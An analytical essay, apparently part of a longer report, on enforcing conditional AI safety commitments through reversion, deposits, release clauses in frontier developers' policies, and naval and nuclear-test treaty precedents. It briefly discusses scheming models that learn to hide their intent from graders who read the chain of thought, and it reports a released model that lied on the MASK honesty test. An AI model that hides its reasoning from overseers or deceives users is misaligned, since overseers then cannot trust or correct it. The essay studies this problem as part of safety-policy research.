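The standard response to defection in a repeated game is to stop cooperating. For AI developers this means reversion, in which the developers that kept to a safety practice drop it once they discover that another has broken it. In the earlier calculation of the longest tolerable detection lag, reversion cut the defector's payoff from 5 a month to 1. If the defector instead keeps some of the customers it won by cheating and still gets 2, the longest tolerable lag falls from about 13.5 months to 7.9, or from 4.4 months to 2.6 when the race might end soon. If it gets 3 or more after reversion, it gains by cheating however quickly the others find out.

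### What the punisher risks

In the example, a developer whose rival cheats raises its own payoff from 0 to 1 a month by dropping the practice too, so the rival has reason to expect that response. The payoff of 1 already accounts for the danger from the developer's own less safe models. If that danger were greater and the payoff were −0.5, the developer would do better to keep the practice. Dropping safety in response would hurt a defector most when mutual carelessness is very dangerous, but the others are also least likely to do it then.

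For anti-scheming practices, reversion is also slow and hard to undo. Dropping the practice helps a developer only once it has trained a new model, and the defector keeps its advantage until then. A four-month training run would use up almost all of the 4.4-month limit, leaving hardly any time to discover the breach. A developer that let its graders read the chain of thought during that run might teach its model to hide its intent, and it would still have that model after the dispute ended.

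When a company drops safety to punish a rival, everyone else shares the added danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three companies in which a catastrophe at any one destroys the value of all three. In its main scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 6% under a common limit on research and 75% if the companies race. These figures rest on assumptions chosen for illustration, but they show how much danger a return to racing could add. Because each company ignores the losses of the other two, it might carry out a threat that harms the group and the public far more than it benefits the company.

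A developer that values safety for its own sake will struggle to threaten believably to drop a safety practice, just as it struggles to make its original condition believable. Suppose A gains an extra 1.5 a month from keeping the practice, whatever B does. If B cheats, A gets 1.5 by keeping the practice and 1 by dropping it. B can predict that A will keep it, so B can cheat openly and get 5 every month.

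### When the reply comes too late

A defector may also have gained a lasting lead by the time the others respond. This is why hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the agreed pace is half the maximum, a firm that races unnoticed for six months gets ahead by three months of full-speed progress. Once the rival races too, both move at the same speed, so the gap never closes.

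Han, Pereira and colleagues tested reversion in a simulated race in *To regulate or not* (2019). In each round, a developer can play safe, which costs money and moves it forward one step, or play unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it further. The first to finish wins a prize, but an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything. One strategy is to play safe in the first round and then copy the rival's last move.

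This strategy made no difference in short races. In one of the paper's settings, unsafe developers move 1.5 steps a round, the race is 100 steps long, the prize is 10,000 and the market is worth 4 a round. Ignoring the risks of disaster and exposure, an unsafe developer averages about 152.4 a round against a rival that always plays safe and 152.0 against one that copies it. The copier falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up, so the unsafe developer still takes the whole prize. In a race of a million steps, the prize matters much less than the income along the way, and copying reduces the unsafe developer's average from about 2.4 to 2.0. In long races, the threat of copying confined unsafe play to cases where the risk of disaster was lower.

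The time to respond to a violation can also shrink while everyone complies. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies two countries that have paused AI development while their computing power continues to grow. In the example, when the pause starts, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, but after two years it would need less than six. The agreement holds only while the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond, so it fails after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, and the analysis applies better to a pause than to a training practice, under which everyone's models keep improving.

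### The temptation to forgive

Suppose B cheats, A drops the safety practice in response, and both now get 1 a month. B apologises and proposes returning to the practice, which would give each of them 3 a month. If A values each month's payoff at 95% of the previous month's, its future payoffs are worth 20 if it keeps up the punishment forever and 60 if it forgives B at once. A therefore has as much reason as B to renegotiate. But if B expects to be forgiven as soon as it is caught, it gains 2 for every month it cheats and loses nothing afterwards.

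This is why Barrett required a treaty's punishments to be renegotiation-proof. One solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. B could keep the practice for a month while A doesn't, giving A 5 and B 0. A would have no reason to end the punishment early. B would accept it to get back to 3 a month, but would lose more than it had gained from a month of cheating. However, A would have to train unsafely to collect its reward, and developers can't drop a training practice for a month and then undo the effects. If B paid A money instead, A would still have a reason to insist on the punishment, and both could keep the practice.

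### The case for keeping reversion

Reversion limits the victim's loss. A developer that could never drop the practice might refuse to sign, for fear of being stuck at 0 a month until the race ended. Reversion also needs no court, deposit or outside body, so developers can use it even when every other penalty has failed.

Dropping safety may also deter a rival that fears a careless race. Fudenberg and Koh study a threat to race forever if either firm departs from the agreed pace. If the firms can see each other's progress, the threat sustains a safe pace permanently whenever both would earn more that way than by racing. This assumes the danger is low enough that a firm would prefer to race if its rival did. If the danger is higher, the threat is not credible, but the firms in their model hold back without it.

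That result is less reassuring when developers disagree about the danger. The less likely a developer thinks scheming is, the less the prospect of a careless race will deter it from cheating. Reversion therefore works best against rivals that share the victim's fear of scheming, and those rivals are the least likely to cheat.

### A model of voluntary commitments

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds agreements and sanctions to the short version of the race. Two developers can promise to play safe, but the agreement takes effect only if both promise. A developer that promises and then plays unsafe may face a sanction that slows it down. Developers that refuse to promise can play safe or unsafe without sanction.

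The simulation has 100 players, who tend to copy whoever earns more. They can follow five strategies:

| Strategy | Promises to be safe? | Conduct if both promise | Conduct without an agreement | Sanctions cheats? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | Yes |
| Passive signatory | Yes | Safe | Unsafe | No |
| False signatory | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | No |
| Safe non-signatory | No | No agreement | Safe | No |
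| Open risk-taker | No | No agreement | Unsafe | No |

Signatories that don't punish cheats free-ride on those that do, because sanctioning a cheat also slows the enforcer down. In another version, an institution outside the race imposes the sanctions, so no player has to slow itself down to punish a cheat.

When unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the best outcome depends on the risk that an always-unsafe developer has a disaster. If that risk is below 33%, developers do best as a group when they are all unsafe. If it is above 78%, they choose safety without sanctions. Between these limits, they would do better if everyone were safe, but most are unsafe without sanctions.

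In two situations, commitments did better than unconditional sanctions, which punish unsafe play whether or not the developer promised to avoid it. When the risk was low, unconditional sanctions that hurt the target a lot and the punisher little suppressed risk-taking that would have benefited the developers as a group. With commitments, open risk-takers escaped punishment and prevailed. When the risk was intermediate and imposing sanctions hurt the punisher a lot, commitments reduced unsafe play. In that case, enforcers beat open risk-takers because they played safe with each other but unsafe with anyone who refused to promise. When the risk was high, safe play prevailed under both systems. Results were similar when an institution imposed the sanctions, though weaker sanctions did less to reduce unsafe play at intermediate risk.

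The model assumes perfect detection. A partner or institution sees every breach after the round in which it occurs, can punish it in the next, and never accuses an honest developer by mistake. The 2019 model included a chance of being found out in each round, but this one does not. The results therefore show what sanctions can achieve when every breach is detected.

The sanctions are also severe. In the main examples, they cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, half a safe developer's normal speed of 1. When a sanction slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some false signatories survived. The advantage at low risk is also less relevant to scheming, because the model includes only the developers' own payoffs. If most of the harm would fall on the public, developers could benefit as a group from risks that nobody else would accept.

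### Penalties that leave the safety practice in place

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) suggests ways for safe developers to slow an unsafe one, such as reporting it to the authorities and the media or refusing to share or collaborate with it. The table compares these with other penalties that don't require anyone to train less safely.

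| Penalty | What the defector loses | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Forfeited deposit | Money that a third party already holds | The gain from cheating may be larger |
| Contract damages | Money paid to the victims | Courts are slow, and losses are hard to prove |
| Publicity | Trust among customers, staff and regulators | Few outsiders understand the practice |
| Loss of shared research | Methods, tools and data | Withholding safety methods adds to the danger |
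| Refusal by customers | Revenue | The defector may have the better product |
| Refusal by cloud suppliers | Computing power | Suppliers lose a large customer |
| Refusal by staff | Skilled labour | Staff may hold shares or fear for their jobs |

A deposit works quickly because nobody has to collect the money after the breach. Suppose cheating gains a developer 2 units a month for four months, or 8 in total, and the other developers have a 50% chance of discovering it. A developer that cheats loses half its deposit on average, so the deposit must be at least 16 units to deter cheating, or $800 million if each unit is worth $50 million. With a 25% chance of discovery, the deposit would have to be at least 32 units.

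An honest developer would pay much less than this. If it could otherwise earn 5% a year on the money, a deposit of 16 would cost it 0.8 a year, while the agreement is worth 24 a year to it (3 a month instead of 1). But a 2% chance each month of losing the deposit through a false accusation would cost it another 3.8 a year on average, assuming it replaced the deposit each time. The agreement should therefore require strong proof before anyone takes the money.

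Deposits work less well if a short lead can decide the race. In the scenario from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a company four months ahead of two rivals who are level with each other would have about a 40% chance of winning the main commercial prize, compared with 33% if all three were level. If the prize were worth 1,000, that lead alone would be worth about 70, and the deposit would have to be almost 160. A trailing developer might not be able to raise that much.

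The parties also have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. If it goes to the other developers, they have a reason not to forgive the breach, but also a reason to make false accusations. If it goes to a charity or a safety fund, they gain nothing by accusing anyone, but may agree to overlook a breach in exchange for a favour. Paying the other developers is probably better, as long as an outside assessor decides whether a breach occurred and the developers can't cancel the penalty among themselves.

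Contract damages normally equal the victim's loss, which may be too little to deter cheating. In the two-developer example, the victim loses 3 a month and the defector gains 2, so damages of 3 a month deter cheating only if the chance of paying them is above two thirds. If the law allowed it, developers could agree in advance on a larger fixed sum, which would also spare victims from proving their losses. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that in related models, a high enough agreed compensation drives out players who promise to cooperate and then cheat. Those agreements also led to more cooperation than punishment without a prior agreement did.

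Publicity costs little and can begin as soon as an assessor confirms the breach. When an agreement sets no other penalties, as with the White House Accord, a company that broke it would mostly risk embarrassment. A technical breach, such as sending graders the wrong part of a transcript, may not embarrass a company for long. Publicity would work better if it triggered a further penalty, such as a clause that let large customers cancel their contracts.

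The objection to withholding safety research from outsiders also applies to defectors, but signatories could withhold commercial benefits instead, such as shared data for training ordinary skills. Cloud suppliers could also refuse to serve a defector. This comes closest to the sanction in the 2021 model because it directly slows the defector. But a supplier that has invested in the developer may be reluctant to refuse, and a developer with its own data centres could carry on. Staff could refuse to work on a model trained in breach of the agreement, which would do the most harm to the developer if only a few people knew how to finish the model.

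None of these penalties alone removes a lead the defector has already gained. The agreement could also require the defector to withdraw the model it trained in breach, stop using that model's outputs to train others, and return to an unaffected version. The defector might forfeit half its deposit when the assessor confirmed the breach, and the rest if it hadn't withdrawn the model within 30 days. The other developers could keep the safety practice during those 30 days and consider dropping it only if the defector still hadn't withdrawn the model.

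## Company safety policies that loosen when rivals do less

A release clause lets a developer loosen or drop a safety duty if its rivals don't have the same one. The naval treaties of the 1930s had a similar term, the escalator clause. Under a matching pledge, the developer instead starts without the duty and takes it on once a rival does.

If A can always see what B is doing, both promises have the same result, because A follows the practice only while B does. They differ when A is unsure. Suppose a matching pledge binds A only once it is 90% sure that B is following the practice, and a release clause frees A only once it is 90% sure that B isn't. If A thinks there is a 60% chance that B is following the practice, neither condition is met, so A has to follow the practice only under the release clause. A release clause therefore protects the practice better when rivals are secretive, provided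 that A can't free itself just by declaring that it is sure.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its central promise, to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in response to rivals only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent global catastrophe, and would first consult governments.

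The October 2024 version widened this exception. If another developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did so, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, so a reader could easily take the promise as unconditional.

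Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this arrangement in February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to alone. An appendix lists three situations in which rivals' conduct matters:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it does, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
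- **Rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then at least match their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary.
- **A rival has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the improvement, but won't necessarily delay anything.

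The change reversed the burden of proof. The 2024 wording bound Anthropic unless it found a rival falling short, whereas version 3.0 requires it to delay only if it has good evidence about all its competitors. Anthropic admits that it will often lack this information. One careless competitor close to the frontier is enough to remove both duties to delay.

Later revisions left these conditions in place. According to Anthropic's list of changes (2026), version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Because this is a statement of intent, nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it.

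Version 3.4 also redefines "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. The threshold would not be met if AI tools made research much faster but other factors kept overall progress steady. Both duties to delay depend on this term, so each new definition changes when they begin.

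In November Anthropic said it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus in which the company bases this conclusion on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". An outside reviewer such as METR may disagree, but only the company's own determination counts under the policy.

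If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, its duties under the policy depend on its competitors. The leading US developers are so close together that Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one. It would also need strong evidence that all of them had contained the risk. The policy may therefore not require Anthropic to delay anything, even now. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company nevertheless put off the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, to improve safeguards.

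### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the other developers

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, allows OpenAI to loosen its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

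The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is vaguer. It recommends some measures for the whole industry because they do much less good if only one company adopts them. Google DeepMind warns that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Protection against theft is an example, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal an equally capable one from another.

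| | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges rivals | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Evidence | A rival at or near a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Clear or strong evidence needed for the duty to apply at all | Rigorous confirmation of the rival's release | No stated standard |
| How far the duty drops | No stated limit | The duty to delay ends | Safeguards must stay above the rival's | No stated limit |
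| Notice | Acknowledges the overall risk | Regular risk reports | Public announcement | None promised |
| Return of the duty | Not stated | Implied, if the conditions hold again | Not stated | Not stated |

Under each of these policies, the company that would gain from loosening its safeguards also decides whether its rivals have fallen short. Anthropic has the most elaborate internal check. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the risk report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. The report must also compare Anthropic's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company did to encourage regulation.

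METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' policies and found that nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. All twelve also provide for updates, so any of these companies could loosen its policy by rewriting it, even if the current version allows loosening only when rivals do less. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and it doesn't have to publish a new version until the day that version takes effect.

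The law does little to stop companies from loosening their safety policies when rivals do less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic wrote a separate, much thinner document to satisfy the law, which leaves its more detailed policy voluntary.

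A duty can also loosen if a company measures a model's danger against whatever tools are already available, because a rival's release of a model without safeguards raises that baseline and makes the company's next model seem to add less danger. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline, asking how much a model helps a novice make a known biological weapon compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a baseline without generative AI for the same kind of risk. Meta's thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, and could shift as rivals release more if Meta counts their models among the alternatives.

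### The dispute over stopping alone

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The company had hoped that its policy would become an industry standard or shape legislation. In an announcement quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, it conceded that only some of these hopes had come true.

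Another reason, according to Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, is that the duty to stop created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. A company that can release itself from the duty has less to lose from a bad test result, so it may test more honestly.

Critics expect the same competitive pressure to weaken every promise. Gallagher cites a 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate anything that reduced returns. Gallagher concludes that rules that companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks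 why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. Because the company can change the new policy at any time, thezvi regards it as a plan that depends on trust.

Amodei thinks competition can also raise standards. He asks recruits who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. But if he is right, a company that keeps a practice its rivals lack is at less of a disadvantage than it seems, which weakens the case for letting companies loosen their policies when rivals do less.

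The defence of loosening a safety policy when rivals do less is most convincing when the policy requires a long halt. It is much weaker for a training practice such as keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought, because a delay of a few weeks doesn't let a rival take the lead.

The argument that one more unsafe model adds little risk also applies better to weapons than to scheming. If a rival's model already helps terrorists build weapons, A's safeguards may prevent little extra harm. But a rival's scheming model doesn't make A's less dangerous. Suppose the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and A's has a 2% chance with the safety practice and 10% without it. If the risks are independent, dropping the practice raises the chance of at least one disaster from about 12% to 19%. That is an increase of about seven percentage points, compared with eight if the rival didn't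 exist.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the eight commitments the White House began securing in 2023. They split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

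The average score was 54%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had mostly not promised to publish this information, and they have good reasons to keep security measures secret. Some of those that scored zero on protecting weights hardly develop models. A high score doesn't show that the promise changed anything either, since the company may have done the same work without it. The study is better evidence that outsiders can't tell whether companies keep such promises than that companies break them.

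That is a serious problem for release clauses. If the commitments had let each company relax its security when rivals' public documents didn't show equivalent protection, all 16 could have done so immediately, even though nobody knew how many had actually fallen short.

Even with public evidence, companies and critics disagree about what counts as a breach. According to Gallagher, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 without the misalignment safeguards that critics thought its framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. xAI had set a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. No independent body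 could settle either dispute before the model was released, and a competitor looking for an excuse to loosen its own safeguards could have cited both.

### When two release clauses set each other off

Suppose two developers, A and B, each test a new model for 100 days before using it. Each may shorten its testing if the other tests less, as long as it still tests one day longer than the other. But each sees only what the other publishes, so it underestimates the other's testing by five days.

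B thinks A tests for 95 days, so it cuts its own testing to 96 days. A thinks B tests for 91 days and cuts to 92. B then cuts to 88. After ten cuts, A tests for 60 days and B for 64. Both have followed their clauses, and neither wanted to test less than the other.

Each cut leaves a company testing for four days less than the other, because it underestimates the other's testing by five days and adds a margin of only one. A margin of at least five days would have prevented the first cut. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival therefore works only if the margin is larger than OpenAI's likely error about the rival. An outside assessor that could see both companies' full tests would remove most of the error.

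The companies could also agree that a cut made under a release clause never entitles another company to make one. B's mistake would then shorten its own testing by four days but give no one else grounds to cut. Requiring B to announce its plan 30 days ahead could prevent even that loss, because A would have time to show the assessor that it really tested for 100 days.

These terms don't help when a third company, C, really does test for only 40 days. A and B could then each cut to 41 days, letting one careless developer set the standard for everyone, as critics fear. A fixed minimum would prevent this. If it were 80 days, A and B could cut their testing by at most a fifth, whatever C did.

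The duty also needs a rule for when it resumes. If A and B each wait for the other to restore its tests first, both will stay at the lower level even after C has improved. To prevent this, the release could expire for both on the same date, for example after six months, unless the assessor found that C was still falling short.

A minimum is harder to set for a practice that a developer either follows or doesn't, such as not letting graders see the chain of thought. Even a short lapse could do lasting damage to a model, so an agreement could keep that rule binding even when rivals do less and let developers drop only more expensive duties, such as avoiding a more efficient architecture.

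## Conditional moratoria and escalator clauses in arms control

Long before AI developers considered conditional safety commitments, governments accepted military limits on the condition that their rivals did too. The history of their agreements on warships, nuclear tests and the conduct of war shows what happened when a rival did not join or broke the rules.

### The escalator clause of 1930

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of Britain, the United States and Japan. France and Italy did not join this part of the treaty, so the other three wanted protection in case an outsider built more ships. Under Article 21, the escalator clause, a party could exceed its limits if it judged that an outsider's new ships had materially affected its national security. It had to tell the other two how many tons it would add, in which class of ship, and why. They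 could then make a proportionate increase, so none of the three would gain on the others.

American officials disagreed about whether the United States could build heavy cruisers as a "proportionate" response to another party's light ones. Each country could decide for itself whether its security was at risk. In 1936 the US State Department told Japan that it did not question Japan's right to be the "sole judge" of this, as long as Japan used Article 21.

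Britain invoked the clause in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers above its limit. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) reports that the United States "very reluctantly" decided to do the same, and that Japan planned to keep a corresponding excess of destroyers and submarines. Japan gave formal notice on 28 December, according to the Evening Post's *Escalator Clause* (1936), three days before the limits expired. All three countries followed the procedure, but this was an easy test because they were only keeping old ships under a treaty that was about to end.

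### The limit of 14 inches

Japan had already announced it would leave the naval treaties at the end of 1936. Hall (1982), in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, describes the attempt to replace them. Japan demanded the right to a fleet as large as America's, and left the London conference in January 1936 when the others refused. Italy would not sign while it was under sanctions for invading Ethiopia. Britain, the United States and France signed a treaty in March that limited the size and guns of each ship but not the number of ships. President Roosevelt had told his delegates he would accept such a treaty as second best if it let the parties respond to an outsider that exceeded the limits.

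The Second London Naval Treaty of 1936, reproduced in full in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. The gun limit had been 16 inches since 1922. It would return to 16 if any of the five powers that had signed the 1922 treaty failed to accept 14 inches by the date the new treaty took effect, or by 1 April 1937 at the latest. The lower limit was therefore an assurance contract that required all five powers to accept it.

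By January 1937 Japan was the only one of the five countries that had not agreed. Cordell Hull, the US secretary of state, lists those that had in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. They included Germany and the Soviet Union, whose consent the condition did not require, though the Soviets kept the right to build two ships with larger guns. Britain appealed to Japan to join them, but Japan refused on 27 March, five days before the deadline, as the foreign secretary told Parliament (Hansard, 1937).

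In June the United States asked the other four powers whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway. It was still willing to do so if they were, according to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)*. Japan again refused, and the United States gave its two new battleships 16-inch guns. Britain had started building its own two, with 14-inch guns, on 1 January, three months before the deadline. Changing the guns would have delayed the ships, so Britain kept guns smaller than the treaty allowed. The specimen AI commitment avoids this problem by starting the duty two months after the deadline for signing.

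Japan's refusal raised the limit for everyone, including countries content with 14 inches. The treaty still bound the parties to this weaker limit, which they had already accepted, whereas an ordinary assurance contract binds no one if too few sign.

### From 35,000 tons to 45,000

The naval history website Navy General Board points out that the tonnage limit had no automatic fallback. If a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, Article 25 let each party depart from them as far as it thought its security required. The party first had to tell the others exactly what it planned, consult them on keeping the departure small, and wait three months. Hall thinks that the treaty's safeguards "appeared to offer loopholes big enough to steam a battleship through", and that one country building in secret could make the treaty worthless.

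In November 1937, Japan secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons with 18.1-inch guns. According to an essay on NavWeaps, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported two months later that Japan had two battleships under construction, both well over the 35,000-ton limit. The British, German and French attachés guessed 45,000 tons, while the Soviet attaché thought the ships would barely exceed the limit.

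In February 1938 Japan refused to give the United States its shipbuilding plans, but there was still a chance to avoid escalation. Herschel Johnson, an American diplomat in London, reports in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that the Japanese ambassador had asked what assurances would be enough. Britain suggested that Japan state that it was not building any ships outside the limits and did not intend to, specify maximum tonnages and gun sizes, and promise to give warning of any change. Japan gave no such assurance.

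Article 25 required an actual ship, which then created a legal difficulty for the Americans. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted there was "no completely convincing evidence" of one. He still wanted to invoke the clause, because Japan's refusal to supply information affected American security. He did not want any new upper limit. The China Mail's *Bigger Battleships* (1938) reports that the British and American notices, delivered at the start of April, cited the lack of Japanese assurances. France had been unable to confirm that Japan was building such ships, and said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European country did.

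Japanese naval circles responded that bigger American ships would compel Japan to build bigger ones too, according to *Navy Strength*, a newspaper report from Paris and Tokyo. The *Yamato* had already been under construction for five months, which shows that a country outside an agreement can blame the agreement's release clause for something the country is already doing.

On 30 June Britain, France and the United States agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. The British navy minister told Parliament that Britain had wanted a lower figure but this was the lowest the parties could agree on (Hansard, 1938). Britain said it would keep its own ships to 40,000 tons for the time being and hoped other European countries would do the same. Germany signed a protocol in similar terms on the same day.

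The clause could not restrain Japan, but it had more effect on the countries that stayed in the treaty. The United States had wanted no limit but accepted one of 45,000 tons, Germany accepted it too, and Italy joined the treaty that December. But the limit was so high that it may not have stopped anyone from building a ship they wanted, and the outbreak of war 14 months later ended it. The clause probably had its greatest effect in 1936, when it made the treaty acceptable to Roosevelt.

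The events of 1938 also expose a gap in the trigger, which covered an outsider building a large ship but not one refusing to say whether it was doing so. Hull correctly suspected that Japan was building such ships, but the same reasoning would have released the United States if Japan had been bluffing. AI developers in a similar agreement will encounter refusals to answer more often than proof. Their agreement could make an outsider's refusal grounds for consultation, but require better evidence before anyone drops the safety practice.

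### Two moratoria on nuclear tests

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union did not test either. The suspension would begin on 31 October, when talks on a test ban were due to open in Geneva. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested on 1 and 3 November and then stopped. Eisenhower said that these tests released the United States from its promise, but that it would continue the suspension for the time being. At the end of 1959 he declared the country free to resume testing, and promised to announce any tests in advance.

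France was not part of the arrangement and exploded its first bomb in Algeria in February 1960. The Soviet Union had promised not to resume testing unless the Western powers did, so it could have cited the French test and resumed immediately, but it waited another 18 months. On 1 September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, it began a series of more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The Soviet government cited the French tests among its reasons when it announced the series, but a series that large takes months to prepare, so the French tests look more like a justification than the cause. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the Soviet series began.

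Only the Soviet Union observed the second moratorium. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped testing on 6 August 1985, invited the United States to join, and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration refused. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and develop new ones, doubted that anyone could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests. Gorbachev let American scientists place seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site, which weakened the objection about verification but not the others. In December 1986 he said the Soviet Union would resume testing after the first American test of the new year. The United States tested on 3 February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed on 26 February.

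Gorbachev's condition meant the Soviet Union would not have to halt its tests forever while the United States continued. But it gave the United States no reason to stop, because the American government preferred testing to a mutual halt. Europe's conditional offers on climate before Kyoto failed for the same reason.

### The American law of 1992 and the test ban treaty

After the Cold War, the United States wrote a conditional ban on nuclear tests into its own law. In October 1992 Congress halted testing for nine months, allowed up to 15 more tests before the end of September 1996, and prohibited all tests after that unless another country tested. No president used the 15-test allowance. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, which lifted the prohibition, but the United States did not resume testing then or after North Korea's six tests between 2006 and 2017.

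The United States refrained from nuclear testing for longer than the law required, partly because it had little to lose by stopping. It had already carried out more than 1,000 tests, compared with about 45 by China, and could study its weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments. A country with extensive test data loses less from a freeze than one still developing its weapons. Similarly, a leading AI developer may lose less than a follower from a rule that bans new methods.

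The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make the halt in nuclear testing permanent and universal. The conference that negotiated it required consensus and did not reach it. IPPNW, a physicians' campaign against nuclear weapons, explains in *30 years later* (2026) that supporters instead took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote. But the treaty takes effect only when 44 named countries, those with nuclear weapons or the means to develop them, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it.

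The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) gives the position 30 years later. Tonga's ratification in July brought the number of parties to 179, but nine of the 44 are missing:

- The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed the treaty but not ratified it.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified, then revoked its ratification in 2023.

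Russia revoked its ratification to put itself on the same footing as the United States, according to the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). India objected from the start, partly because the list made the treaty depend on a country that had refused to join. Requiring only a set number of ratifications, some of them from nuclear powers, would have brought the treaty into force years ago. The treaty would then have bound its members but not the absent powers, an outcome the negotiators had wanted to avoid.

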